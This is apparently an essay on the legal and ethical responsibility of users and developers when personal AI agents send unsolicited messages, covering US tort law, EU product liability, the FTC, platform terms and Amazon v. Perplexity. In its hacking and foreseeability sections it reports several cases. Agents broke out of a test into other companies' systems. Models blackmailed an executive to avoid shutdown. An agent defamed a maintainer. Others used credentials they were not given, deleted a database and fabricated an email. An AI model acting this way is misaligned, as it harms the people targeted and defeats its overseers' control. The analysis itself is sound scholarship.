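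The court stressed that email has no special immunity. Depending on its content, an email can be defamatory, disclose private facts, interfere with a contract or inflict emotional distress.

### Intrusion and harassment

Most US states recognize a privacy tort called intrusion upon seclusion, which covers intentional intrusions on another person's private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. According to the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a few unwanted phone calls aren't enough; they must be so persistent and frequent that they amount to "hounding". One unprompted email falls far short of that. Forty of the runaway texts to one person at 3 a.m. might qualify, but only if the intrusion was intentional.

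Harassment laws have the same limitation. A federal statute makes it a crime to ring someone's phone repeatedly "with intent to harass". California lets people seek a restraining order against harassment, which can include a series of messages, but the conduct must be "knowing and willful". These laws suit cases where a user tells an agent to text an ex-partner every hour, because the user chose both the target and the purpose, but not cases where a fault causes the agent to send the messages.

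The intent requirement in hacking law is difficult to apply when software acts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). On 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that the reports on OpenAI's agents "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

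No employee told the agents to hack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that under the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't pursue a charge under the law as it stands. The companies' likely defense is that they didn't know agents could do this, but Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, thinks only the first company could claim that.

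Kajunju's argument proves less than he suggests, because a company may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that one is breaking into a particular computer at a given time. That seems closer to recklessness or carelessness than to intent.

Ohm's substitution also works for the runaway texts. Replacing "the agent" with "the user" in the log would make them look like a harassment campaign, but the real user may have been asleep. Attributing the software's aims to the user, as Gervais and Nay might, wouldn't necessarily help the recipients either. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorized scope. A court that looked for an aim behind the texts would probably find an everyday task rather than a wish to harass anyone.

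Congress may change hacking law, but the current proposals wouldn't help recipients of unsolicited agent messages. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) reports that Ohm suggested letting people sue when an agent commits a cyberattack, and imposing strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for serious injury or death. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to penalize developers for hacking by their agents. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm also pointed to existing law on negligence, product liability, and unfair or deceptive practices. These generally don't require intent.

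### Scott Shambaugh and defamation

Yao gives the example of an AI agent that published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, published a blog post that drew on research into his past work and accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. The person running the agent reportedly hadn't reviewed the post.

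The agent's first contact gave Shambaugh no legal claim. Open-source projects invite strangers to submit code, and a poor submission takes up only a volunteer's time. The blog post could support a defamation claim because it conveyed damaging statements about him to other people.

Shambaugh would need to identify a false statement of fact. Calling someone a gatekeeper, or guessing that they are insecure, is usually opinion, which US law protects. He wrote that the post presented invented details as truth, and those details would be his best basis for a claim.

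He would also have to prove fault. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a home assistant overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts vicious lies about the coworker on Twitter. The article raises the concern that defamation law tends to presuppose intent. In the United States, however, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove only that the defendant was careless, both about whether the statement was true and about letting it reach others. Someone who gives an agent a blog and never reads the posts could well be careless.

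The claim becomes much harder to prove if a court decides that Shambaugh is a public figure in the debate over AI-written code. He would then have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and a defendant who never read the post didn't know what it said.

Developers have had some success against defamation claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's claim over ChatGPT's false statement that he had embezzled money. The judge ruled this way partly because the journalist using ChatGPT had seen warnings that it could be wrong. That defense is weaker when an agent publishes blog posts or sends emails, because their readers haven't seen the developer's warnings.

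Liability for the unprompted email depends largely on who receives it. An email that falsely accuses a roofer of theft doesn't defame him if it goes only to him, but it can if the agent copies in one of his customers.

### What care requires of a user

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and so causing harm that the law compensates. No court seems to have decided what reasonable care requires of a private person who uses an AI agent, but three of the user's choices are likely to matter.

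The user decides what access to give, and someone who wants help with a calendar has little reason to let the agent send mail. But limiting access isn't always enough. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, hit a problem with its login details. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the agent found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the main database. One might reasonably expect an engineer to keep such keys out of an agent's reach, but it would be harsh to expect that of someone who signed up for Muse to sell a keyboard.

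The user also decides whether to heed warnings. "AI can make mistakes" gives the user almost no notice that the agent might text strangers at night. A user who dismisses a more specific warning, that the agent may contact people without asking the user first, can't easily call the resulting message unforeseeable. OpenClaw's creator said his tool was for technically skilled people, which helps him more against an engineer who ignored the guidelines than against a beginner whom a friend persuaded to install it.

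A user is most clearly at fault when they know the agent is sending unsolicited messages and don't stop it. Someone who wakes up to find that the agent has texted 50 strangers, and leaves it running until evening, can't claim that the later texts were a surprise. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is stronger here than in hacking law, because negligence requires only that the user should have foreseen the harm. It can also be careless not to check what the agent is doing, and a user who has told it to write to strangers every day should probably look at its sent messages now and then.

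### Whether sending without approval is a design defect

In many US states, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. An alternative exists, since Meta states that Muse asks before it sends an email. A plaintiff would find it harder to show that an agent without this check isn't reasonably safe.

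A developer can argue that the user turned off the confirmation check, and that an agent that always asks isn't much use. That is a good answer to a complaint from the user, but a poor one to a stranger who had no say in the setting. The agent could also ask only in certain cases, such as before its first message to a new person or before it gives out a home address, even if the user has chosen "Allow Always" for routine replies. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require confirmation for high-risk acts, but no court has adopted it.

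Some courts have doubted that software is a "product", but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, so plaintiffs can at least argue that it is one. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then, he says, have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that what passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once the industry's standards settle.

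A recipient may not need to explain how the model failed. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. Five hundred unwanted texts are similar evidence that something went wrong, but they don't show whose fault it was. It is easier to infer fault by a company that runs the agent on its own servers than by OpenClaw's contributors, because an OpenClaw user might have changed the code.

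Even if a claimant proves a defect, US product-liability law mostly covers injury to people and damage to property. It does not normally cover lost time or a cancelled job.

### How often agents act without permission

Developers are responsible mainly for risks they could have foreseen. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 models as email agents at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

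These numbers don't measure how often models would send harmful emails in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and the models are now old. But after this test, a developer can't credibly say that nobody imagined a model with email access sending a harmful email that no one had asked for.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes more ordinary behavior. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, the model sometimes made one up and sent it. In another case it lacked a login, so it found and used someone else's access token. The agent at PocketOS, which ran on this model, did much the same thing about two months later. The card doesn't give a rate for either behavior, but a developer that read the card before building a product on Opus 4.6 had specific notice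 of both.

Chris Painter, president of the testing organization METR, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Liu. That is 7% of the agents, but they were exchanging files and messages, so the breach was closer to a single event than to 700 separate failures. The agents were also taking a hacking test, so the figure is a poor guide to the behavior of agents that book restaurant tables.

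One reported case involves a personal agent. According to Axios, an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class.

There seems to be no published figure for how often personal agents message strangers without permission in normal use, but a court may not need one. Foreseeability usually concerns the general kind of harm, not its exact rate or cause, and programs were repeating actions too many times long before language models existed.

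### Illustration: the cost of an approval step

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would cost less than the harm it prevents, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The same comparison can apply to approvals, though every number here is invented.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages a year, of which 950 are routine and 50 are risky because they make a commitment, reveal private details or accuse somebody of something. One in 100 messages of each kind is a mistake that the user would have caught. A routine mistake takes up five minutes of the recipient's time, and a risky one costs the recipient $300, about what a roofer might lose by turning down another job. Time is worth $24 an hour, so a 15-second approval costs 10 cents.

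The agent also has a 1% chance each year of a fault that sends 500 texts, each wasting 30 seconds of the recipient's time. A limit could stop the agent after 20 texts in an hour and ask the user whether to continue. Suppose the limit also interrupts the user by mistake twice a year.

| Precaution | Yearly cost to the user | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every routine message | $95 | $19 |
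| Approve every risky message | $5 | $150 |
| Stop after 20 texts in an hour | $0.20 | $0.96 |

On these numbers, it would be careless to omit either the limit or the approval of risky messages, but not to omit the approval of routine ones. The result for risky messages holds even if the user taps "yes" without reading four times out of five, because the approvals still prevent $30 of harm for at most $5. The main difficulty is getting the software to recognize which messages are risky.

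All three precautions burden the user but mostly benefit strangers, so many users will turn them off if they can. This is a reason to judge developers by their default settings and by how easily users can change them.

The calculation only shows whether someone was careless. The limit on texts is worth having in this example, but a recipient probably couldn't sue over its absence because the harm it prevents is wasted time.

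### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, makes some of these claims much easier to prove. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness or have bought the product. The developer can be liable as the manufacturer, and the model provider as the maker of a defective component. Agents placed on the market before that date stay under the old rules, though a substantial update may count as a new product.

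The directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects OpenClaw's volunteers, but not a company that builds their code into a paid service.

A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. An agent that sends 500 unwanted texts while doing an everyday task could well meet this second condition.

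But the directive covers only some losses. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they use it exclusively for work, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial loss or a violation of privacy alone. The roofer who turned down another job would get nothing under the directive, and neither would someone who spent the night deleting texts.

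European data protection law compensates non-material harm, but claimants must prove they suffered it. In January 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to award €500 to a man who had received one unsolicited advertising email, because he hadn't shown that it caused him any damage.

### The FTC and state attorneys general

A regulator can act on many small harms that nobody would sue over individually. In September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that businesses using AI agents remain responsible when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). He also suggested that developers should be liable when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying the FTC is investigating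 the industry and plans to demand information and compel executives to testify.

Ferguson used to be more cautious about blaming the maker of a general tool. As a commissioner, he disagreed with the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews when users asked for them (Ferguson, 2024). The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, when he was chairman. The two positions are compatible if responsibility depends on who gave the instruction, since Rytr's users asked for the reviews, while OpenAI set up the hacking test. On that view, the introduction emails are mainly the designer's responsibility. The unprompted email is closer to being the developer's, because the user asked for nothing and the developer built the loop that produced it.

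A chairman's remarks don't bind courts, and the FTC must still apply the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Act can apply to an individual in business, such as the designer, but is unlikely to apply to someone booking dinner or to a private user whose agent malfunctions.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long accepted that a small harm to many people can be substantial. This test fits the developer of a popular agent much better than tort law does, since recipients can't avoid messages from software they never chose to use. The developer could argue that recipients aren't its consumers, but the Act doesn't require them to be its customers. A deception case would be simpler. If a developer promised users that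 its agent always asked before sending a message, and it didn't, the FTC could act on the broken promise without deciding what the developer owes recipients.

Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. They often can under state consumer-protection laws, but many of those laws require a loss of money or property. State attorneys general face fewer obstacles, and more than a dozen have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. MLex (2026) reports doubts about whether these laws cover internal tests of products that aren't on sale. Those doubts wouldn't apply to an agent that a company already offers to the public.

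### The runaway texts

Suppose the fault starts at 2 a.m. and one old contact, a taxi driver, gets 60 of the texts, which disturb him. He can't claim for trespass, intrusion or harassment, because nobody intended the texts and they didn't damage his phone. He can't claim for defamation either, because they contain nothing false about anyone.

He could probably show that somebody was careless, because a limit of 20 texts an hour would have cost little to add. But a lost night's sleep isn't normally enough for a negligence claim. If the messages filling his screen make him miss a $90 fare, he still faces the problem that US courts usually don't let a stranger recover purely financial losses in negligence. He would have a real claim if the texts had damaged his property, for example by triggering a fault that wiped the phone.

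The user's position changes at 7 a.m., when they see the texts. If they disconnect the agent at once, it is hard to call them careless for anything but the original setup. If they let it keep texting the driver all day after he has begged for the texts to stop, a court could find that the later texts were knowing and willful, and order the user to end them under a harassment law like California's.

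If the same update makes 10,000 users' agents do this, they will send five million texts. The driver's own claim would be no stronger, but the FTC or a state attorney general would have a plausible case against the developer, especially if the developer knew about the fault before releasing the update. An order could require the developer to fix the fault and limit the number of texts agents can send, but the driver might still get no compensation.

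## What platform terms say about automated messages

The taxi driver who got 60 runaway texts may have no claim against anyone, but the companies that carry messages can stop such texts under their terms of service, the contracts people accept when they open an account. The companies don't have to prove that he lost anything. Their terms often forbid messages that the law allows, and some forbid automated sending regardless of content.

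### Messaging apps and social networks

WhatsApp's terms are among the strictest. They prohibit bulk messaging, auto-messaging and auto-dialing, and they limit ordinary accounts to personal use unless WhatsApp agrees otherwise. OpenClaw links to WhatsApp as an extra device on the user's own account, so even one automatic message asking a stranger about a sofa can break the rules. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, lets people talk to its own agent, Muse, inside the app. Because WhatsApp can authorize exceptions, Meta could allow Muse to message strangers there while keeping out a competitor's agent.

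LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to send messages with bots or other automated methods that LinkedIn hasn't authorized. A separate spam policy bars untargeted, irrelevant or obviously unwanted messages. The designer's agent might satisfy the spam policy by tailoring each of its 200 letters, but it would still violate the user agreement as an unauthorized bot.

Telegram and Discord provide a separate type of account for software. A Telegram bot can't start a conversation, so a person has to message it or add it to a group first. Discord labels bot accounts as bots and can close an ordinary account that a program operates. OpenClaw normally connects to both services through bot accounts. On Telegram, this prevents it from sending a stranger an unsolicited first message, without a moderator having to decide whether the message is spam.

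A user can instead run an agent in a personal Telegram account through an unofficial app. Telegram allows such apps but monitors the accounts that use them, and its terms ban spam. If recipients report an account, moderators can stop it from messaging people who haven't saved its number. Telegram also forbids apps from acting for a user without the user's knowledge and consent. This rule would apply if the unprompted email had been a Telegram message.

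Apple's rules for iMessage are looser. Apple's software license has no ban on automation as clear as WhatsApp's, though it does forbid people to use Apple's services to harass others. Apple offers no general interface for sending iMessages from a personal account, and its business channel requires the customer to write first, but a program on the user's own Mac can operate the Messages app. Recipients can report messages from unknown senders to Apple as junk.

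### Email

Google provides an official way for software to send mail from a user's Gmail account, so automation alone isn't prohibited. But Gmail's policies prohibit spam and unsolicited commercial mail. The introduction emails would break that rule even with a CAN-SPAM-compliant footer, so Google's contract is stricter here than federal law.

Google also limits how much email an account can send. Each day, a free Gmail account can send to about 500 recipients, and a paid Workspace account can send about 2,000 messages. A user who exceeds the limit usually has to wait up to 24 hours before sending again. The designer's 200 emails fit within either limit.

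Since February 2024, Google has applied extra rules to bulk senders, those that send about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. They must use technical records to prove that their mail comes from their domain (the part of the address after the @ sign). They must also let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click and honor those requests within two days, while CAN-SPAM allows 10 business days.

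Google counts these messages by domain. If each designer's agent writes from the designer's own domain, none comes close to the 5,000 messages that make a domain's owner a bulk sender. But if a developer sends its users' mail from its own domain, 25 designers with 200 emails each make the developer a bulk sender, whether or not the law treats it as the sender.

Google tells all senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. One complaint in 200 emails is a rate of 0.5%, though Google is unlikely to judge a sender on so few messages. The risk is greater for a developer that sends all its users' email from one domain, because complaints about a few reckless users can send everyone else's mail to the spam folder. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to protect strangers from unwanted messages.

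### Text messages

US carriers require businesses to register if they use software to send texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers. The sender gives its identity, describes its messages and explains how recipients agreed to get them. Twilio, the supplier that Lowry sued along with OpenAI, has blocked such texts from unregistered senders since 2023. Sole traders can use a simpler registration, which limits them to roughly 1,000 texts a day to T-Mobile customers. The designer could use it to text existing clients, but couldn't truthfully explain how strangers had agreed to get messages.

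Twilio's policy requires senders to get consent before the first text and to offer a way to opt out, whether or not the text is marketing. The policy is somewhat less strict when the recipient wrote first or already has a relationship with the sender. The TCPA has no such general rule for texts, because most texts don't count as autodialed after *Facebook v. Duguid*.

This registration doesn't apply when an agent texts from the user's personal phone. The carriers' trade association, CTIA, publishes principles that separate personal from business texting. They count some automation as personal use, such as an automatic reply that the user is driving, and have described typical personal use as up to about 1,000 texts a day at 15 to 60 a minute. A private user's agent can send unwanted texts and still stay well within those figures. CTIA doesn't class a designer looking for clients as a consumer,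 even when the texts come from a personal phone.

| Service | Automation as such | Bulk sending | Unwanted contact | An agent in the user's own account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Breaks the terms with its first automatic message |
| LinkedIn | Forbidden unless authorized | Forbidden as spam | Forbidden | Breaks the terms |
| Discord | Allowed only in bot accounts | Forbidden as spam | Forbidden as spam | Breaks the terms |
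| Telegram | Allowed, but bots can't write first | Forbidden as spam | Forbidden as spam | Breaks the terms if it spams or acts without the user's knowledge |
| iMessage | No clear ban | No published number | Harassment forbidden | Probably allowed unless it harasses people |
| Gmail | Allowed | Limited by number | Spam and unsolicited commercial mail forbidden | Allowed, but not for the introduction emails |
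| Texts from a personal phone | Some allowed | Carriers may filter it | Carriers may filter it | Usually allowed for private users |
| Texts through Twilio | Allowed after registration | Limited by registration | Consent needed before the first text | Breaks the policy if it texts strangers without consent |

### Terms for agents and models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid using their AI for spam. It is unclear whether these bans cover an agent that sends 200 tailored emails, because the companies mostly mention spam alongside fraud, scams or phishing and don't say how many strangers an agent may write to.

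Some terms make the user responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms covered the actions Claude takes as well as what the user types. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta had acquired, has a stronger clause that makes human users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions.

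A clause like this settles who is responsible between Meta and the user. It can't take away a stranger's claim against Meta, because the stranger never agreed to the clause.

Two other kinds of clause, caps and indemnities, determine who pays. A cap limits how much the user can recover from the company. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individuals set it at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's cap was similar but counted six months. An indemnity is a promise to cover the company's losses when somebody else sues it. Anthropic's consumer terms included one, while OpenAI and Google asked for one only from businesses, which could include the designer.

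Suppose the five restaurants that got calls on mobile phones each win $500 from the developer. With an indemnity clause, the developer could try to recover the $2,500 from the user. If the restaurants sue the user instead, and the user seeks to recover the money from the developer for careless design, a $100 liability cap would leave the user paying $2,400. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such clauses, particularly against consumers or when the company behaved very badly. Neither clause limits what the restaurants can claim from whoever is liable.

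OpenClaw has almost no terms. The reference page *OpenClaw* lists its license as MIT, a short, standard license that lets people use software for nearly anything. The license provides the software "as is," excludes the authors' liability, and contains no ban on spam and no indemnity clause.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so its contributors can't suspend a user whose agent sends strangers unwanted messages. The model provider could cut off that user's access, but not if the user runs a model locally. The messaging services may be the only companies able to intervene.

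Approval steps are mostly product features, and recipients have no contract guaranteeing them. Axios reported that Muse can continue with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized, and that people may start to approve its other requests by reflex. OpenClaw's settings let a user block the messaging tool completely, and a block overrides any permission given elsewhere. A user who only wants a news digest could use that setting to prevent the runaway texts.

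### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may give an agent permission to use their account even though the platform objects. The leading case on this conflict involves Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can browse and buy in a customer's Amazon account. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising the agent as Google's Chrome browser and to make it identify itself, as Amazon's Conditions of Use required.

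Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon, reasoning that a customer's permission couldn't replace Amazon's own. The Ninth Circuit set this order aside on 4 August.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The customer's browser then carries out those instructions. Because Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's directly, the appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

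The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains unlawful access, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

On 18 August, Amazon petitioned the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona, a writer for the legal site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

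For now, a user's permission probably protects a developer from hacking claims in the nine western states if the agent works through the user's own computer. That permission doesn't oblige the platform to give the agent access. The court noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms for users, and it left contract and tort claims open.

Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) gives the example of hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data wasn't unauthorized access, but a trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended in an agreed judgment with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

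Amazon has since changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

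The ruling protects some personal agents better than others. OpenClaw on a user's laptop resembles Comet because the user's machine contacts the platform. Muse runs its browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, and Cooley warns that agents that bypass the user's computer carry more risk. The court distinguished its earlier Power Ventures decision for much the same reason, since Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. A cloud agent that sends messages on LinkedIn after LinkedIn objects closely resembles the conduct in Power Ventures.

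The court also suggested that more autonomous agents might be treated differently. This matters for the unprompted email because the assistant in the Ninth Circuit case carried out its user's specific requests.

If the user is the one who accesses the platform, the platform might sue the user instead. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, raises this possibility. He is concerned that ordinary people may become liable without realizing it if websites keep adding contractual barriers. But he also points out that Amazon had made its refusal clear, and that it isn't obvious why the law should ignore that.

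The case for respecting a platform's refusal to allow AI agents seems stronger for messaging than for shopping. Amazon complains partly that agents bypass the personalized parts of its store, which mainly affects Amazon. A messaging service that keeps bots out also protects people who never chose to deal with them.

### Blocking and suing

Blocking an agent can be much faster than suing over it. Meta declined Amazon's request to remove Amazon's store from its Muse agent, according to Constantin. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, 12 days after the agent's launch. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night. Users saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

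By then, the lawsuit against Perplexity had lasted more than ten months without ever blocking Comet's access. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain that the March order never took effect because of court stays.

A platform can only block an agent it recognizes. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*, explains that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, which Amazon says Muse doesn't do. Amazon blocked it anyway, presumably because its requests come from Meta's cloud. Software running on a user's own laptop is harder to tell from the user, and a messaging service may have to rely on the speed and pattern of the messages, or on complaints, to detect it.

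US law leaves email hosts and phone companies fairly free to block messages. CAN-SPAM doesn't restrict an email host's right to refuse mail, and in 2018 the FCC classified texting in a way that lets phone companies filter unwanted texts. Phone companies must generally connect voice calls, though the FCC allows them to block suspected robocalls.

Recipients usually can't enforce these terms. Google's terms, for example, state that they create no legal rights for third parties, even those who benefit from them. A recipient can report a message, but can't make Google act, or claim compensation if it doesn't. If the recipient also has an account with the service, that contract is unlikely to help, because such services generally disclaim responsibility for what other users send.

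### The runaway texts and the introduction emails

Blocking can do the most good against the runaway texts, because a service can block them even if no one is at fault. If the faulty agent sends 30 texts a minute, all 500 take about 17 minutes. A carrier's filter would prevent 350 of them if it stopped them after five minutes, but none if it took an hour to react.

Filters could easily miss 500 texts sent at that speed, since they fall within CTIA's description of personal use. Identical texts are easier to catch, but an agent may word each one differently. If the agent sent them through an unregistered Twilio number instead, Twilio would block all 500. On WhatsApp, a fault the user didn't know about could make them lose the account they use to talk to their family.

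The introduction emails are slower and less conspicuous. If the agent sends 40 a day from the designer's Gmail account, it will finish in five days without coming near Google's limit. If several bakeries report the first batch as spam, Google might step in before the agent emails the rest. A temporary stop on sending would be a mild penalty, but closing the account would be severe, because the designer would also lose access to invoices and correspondence with existing clients, without a hearing before an independent judge.

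A block also applies to only one service. OpenClaw connects to more than 20, so an agent blocked from the designer's Gmail account may still be able to write through another channel. A court order binds the designer whichever account or agent they use next, so hiring a lawyer may be worthwhile for a bakery in Germany, where a single advertising email can justify such an order. An American bakery has no comparable federal claim over the email, and its most useful step is to click "report spam" before the agent finishes writing to other bakeries.

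## What the user and the developer owe the recipient ethically

A bakery owner who can't sue over an unwanted email may still have good reason to resent it. Legal responsibility depends on statutes and court rulings, and it usually leads to a payment or an order. Moral responsibility is about whether a person acted wrongly, whether others can fairly blame them, and what they should do now, such as explain, apologize or stop. Either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. The restaurant calls may be unlawful even though they wronged nobody. The runaway texts may leave nobody liable, even though a little care would have prevented them.

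### The attention argument

The main argument for restraint has six steps:

1. An unsolicited message takes a stranger's attention, usually for the sender's benefit.
2. People shouldn't take much of a stranger's attention for their own benefit without a reason the stranger could accept.
3. When people wrote each message themselves, the effort kept the number of messages low.
4. An agent removes most of that effort.
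5. The number will therefore stay low only if somebody deliberately limits it.
6. So whoever sets an agent to work owes recipients the restraint that effort used to supply.

The duty in step 2 doesn't depend on the effort of writing, so it still applies even if, as a critic could argue, that effort was an accident of older technology and nobody owes strangers the inconveniences of the past. Letter writers had the same duty, but most met it without thinking because writing is tedious. People whose agents write for them have to think about it, just as someone who buys a loudspeaker has to start thinking about volume.

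Suppose one million users each have an agent send 20 messages to strangers, and each message takes 15 seconds to read. The recipients together spend 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours, which is roughly what 42 people work in a year. Each user accounts for only five minutes of this. A user who wrote the 20 messages personally, at five minutes each, would spend 100 minutes to take up those five minutes. A user who spends one minute instructing an agent takes up five times as much of the recipients' time as their own.

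If the messages are spread evenly over a million recipients, the total is also just five minutes each, which hardly seems a moral problem. It becomes one if the messages are concentrated. If all the agents choose from the same 10,000 well-known people, each person gets 2,000 messages and loses more than eight hours.

Bulk email software had already removed the effort of sending identical messages, and agents also remove the effort of making each message look personal. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) describes a sharp increase in emails that seem to come from an instruction to find 500 writers and YouTubers and send each a customized pitch. These emails often mention a recipient's lesser-known work, which used to be decent evidence that the sender had read it. Sloan calls them dishonest and says they make it harder for sincere people to get their messages read. Part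 of the harm therefore falls on other senders, and the 83,000 hours do not include it.

A lot of unsolicited contact is valuable. Employers want applications, journalists want tips, and a company that overcharged a customer ought to hear about it. These messages are acceptable under the argument above because the recipient could accept the reason for them. The effort that complaining used to take also wasn't always a good thing. Some people gave up on refunds they deserved because the paperwork was too tedious, and an agent that writes the complaint for them corrects an injustice. A user owes much less restraint to a company that made a mistake than to a private person who did nothing wrong.

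Writing a message has also never taken everyone the same effort. A letter that takes a fluent writer five minutes may take an hour in a second language, and some people can't use a phone without help. The blog post *openclaw is spam like any other automated email* (2026), about open-source software projects, accepts AI help for people who aren't native English speakers, provided a human "always presses the 'send' button" and answers for the words. This separates help with writing from the decision to write, which seems right for most people but is too strict for somebody who finds every tap difficult. A cap on the number of new people the agent may contact would protect strangers about as well and be easier for that user.

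Recipients can filter their mail, and many will soon have agents to read it, so a message may take nobody's attention. But recipients then have to obtain and supervise a filter because of other people's choices, and a filter that catches well-tailored pitches will also catch some sincere letters. Some recipients also can't safely ignore a message. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, criticizes an experiment in which an agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel mistaken orders, and sent the police a diagram that they had to return for revision. The estimate of fifteen seconds is far too low for messages like these.

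### The AI Village emails

In December 2025, a group of AI agents emailed hundreds of strangers as an act of kindness. The agents belong to AI Village, an experiment run by a small non-profit called Sage, in which models from several companies pursue goals together. Each agent has its own computer and Gmail account. The agents don't act for a user, so they aren't personal agents, and the organizers fill the roles of both user and developer.

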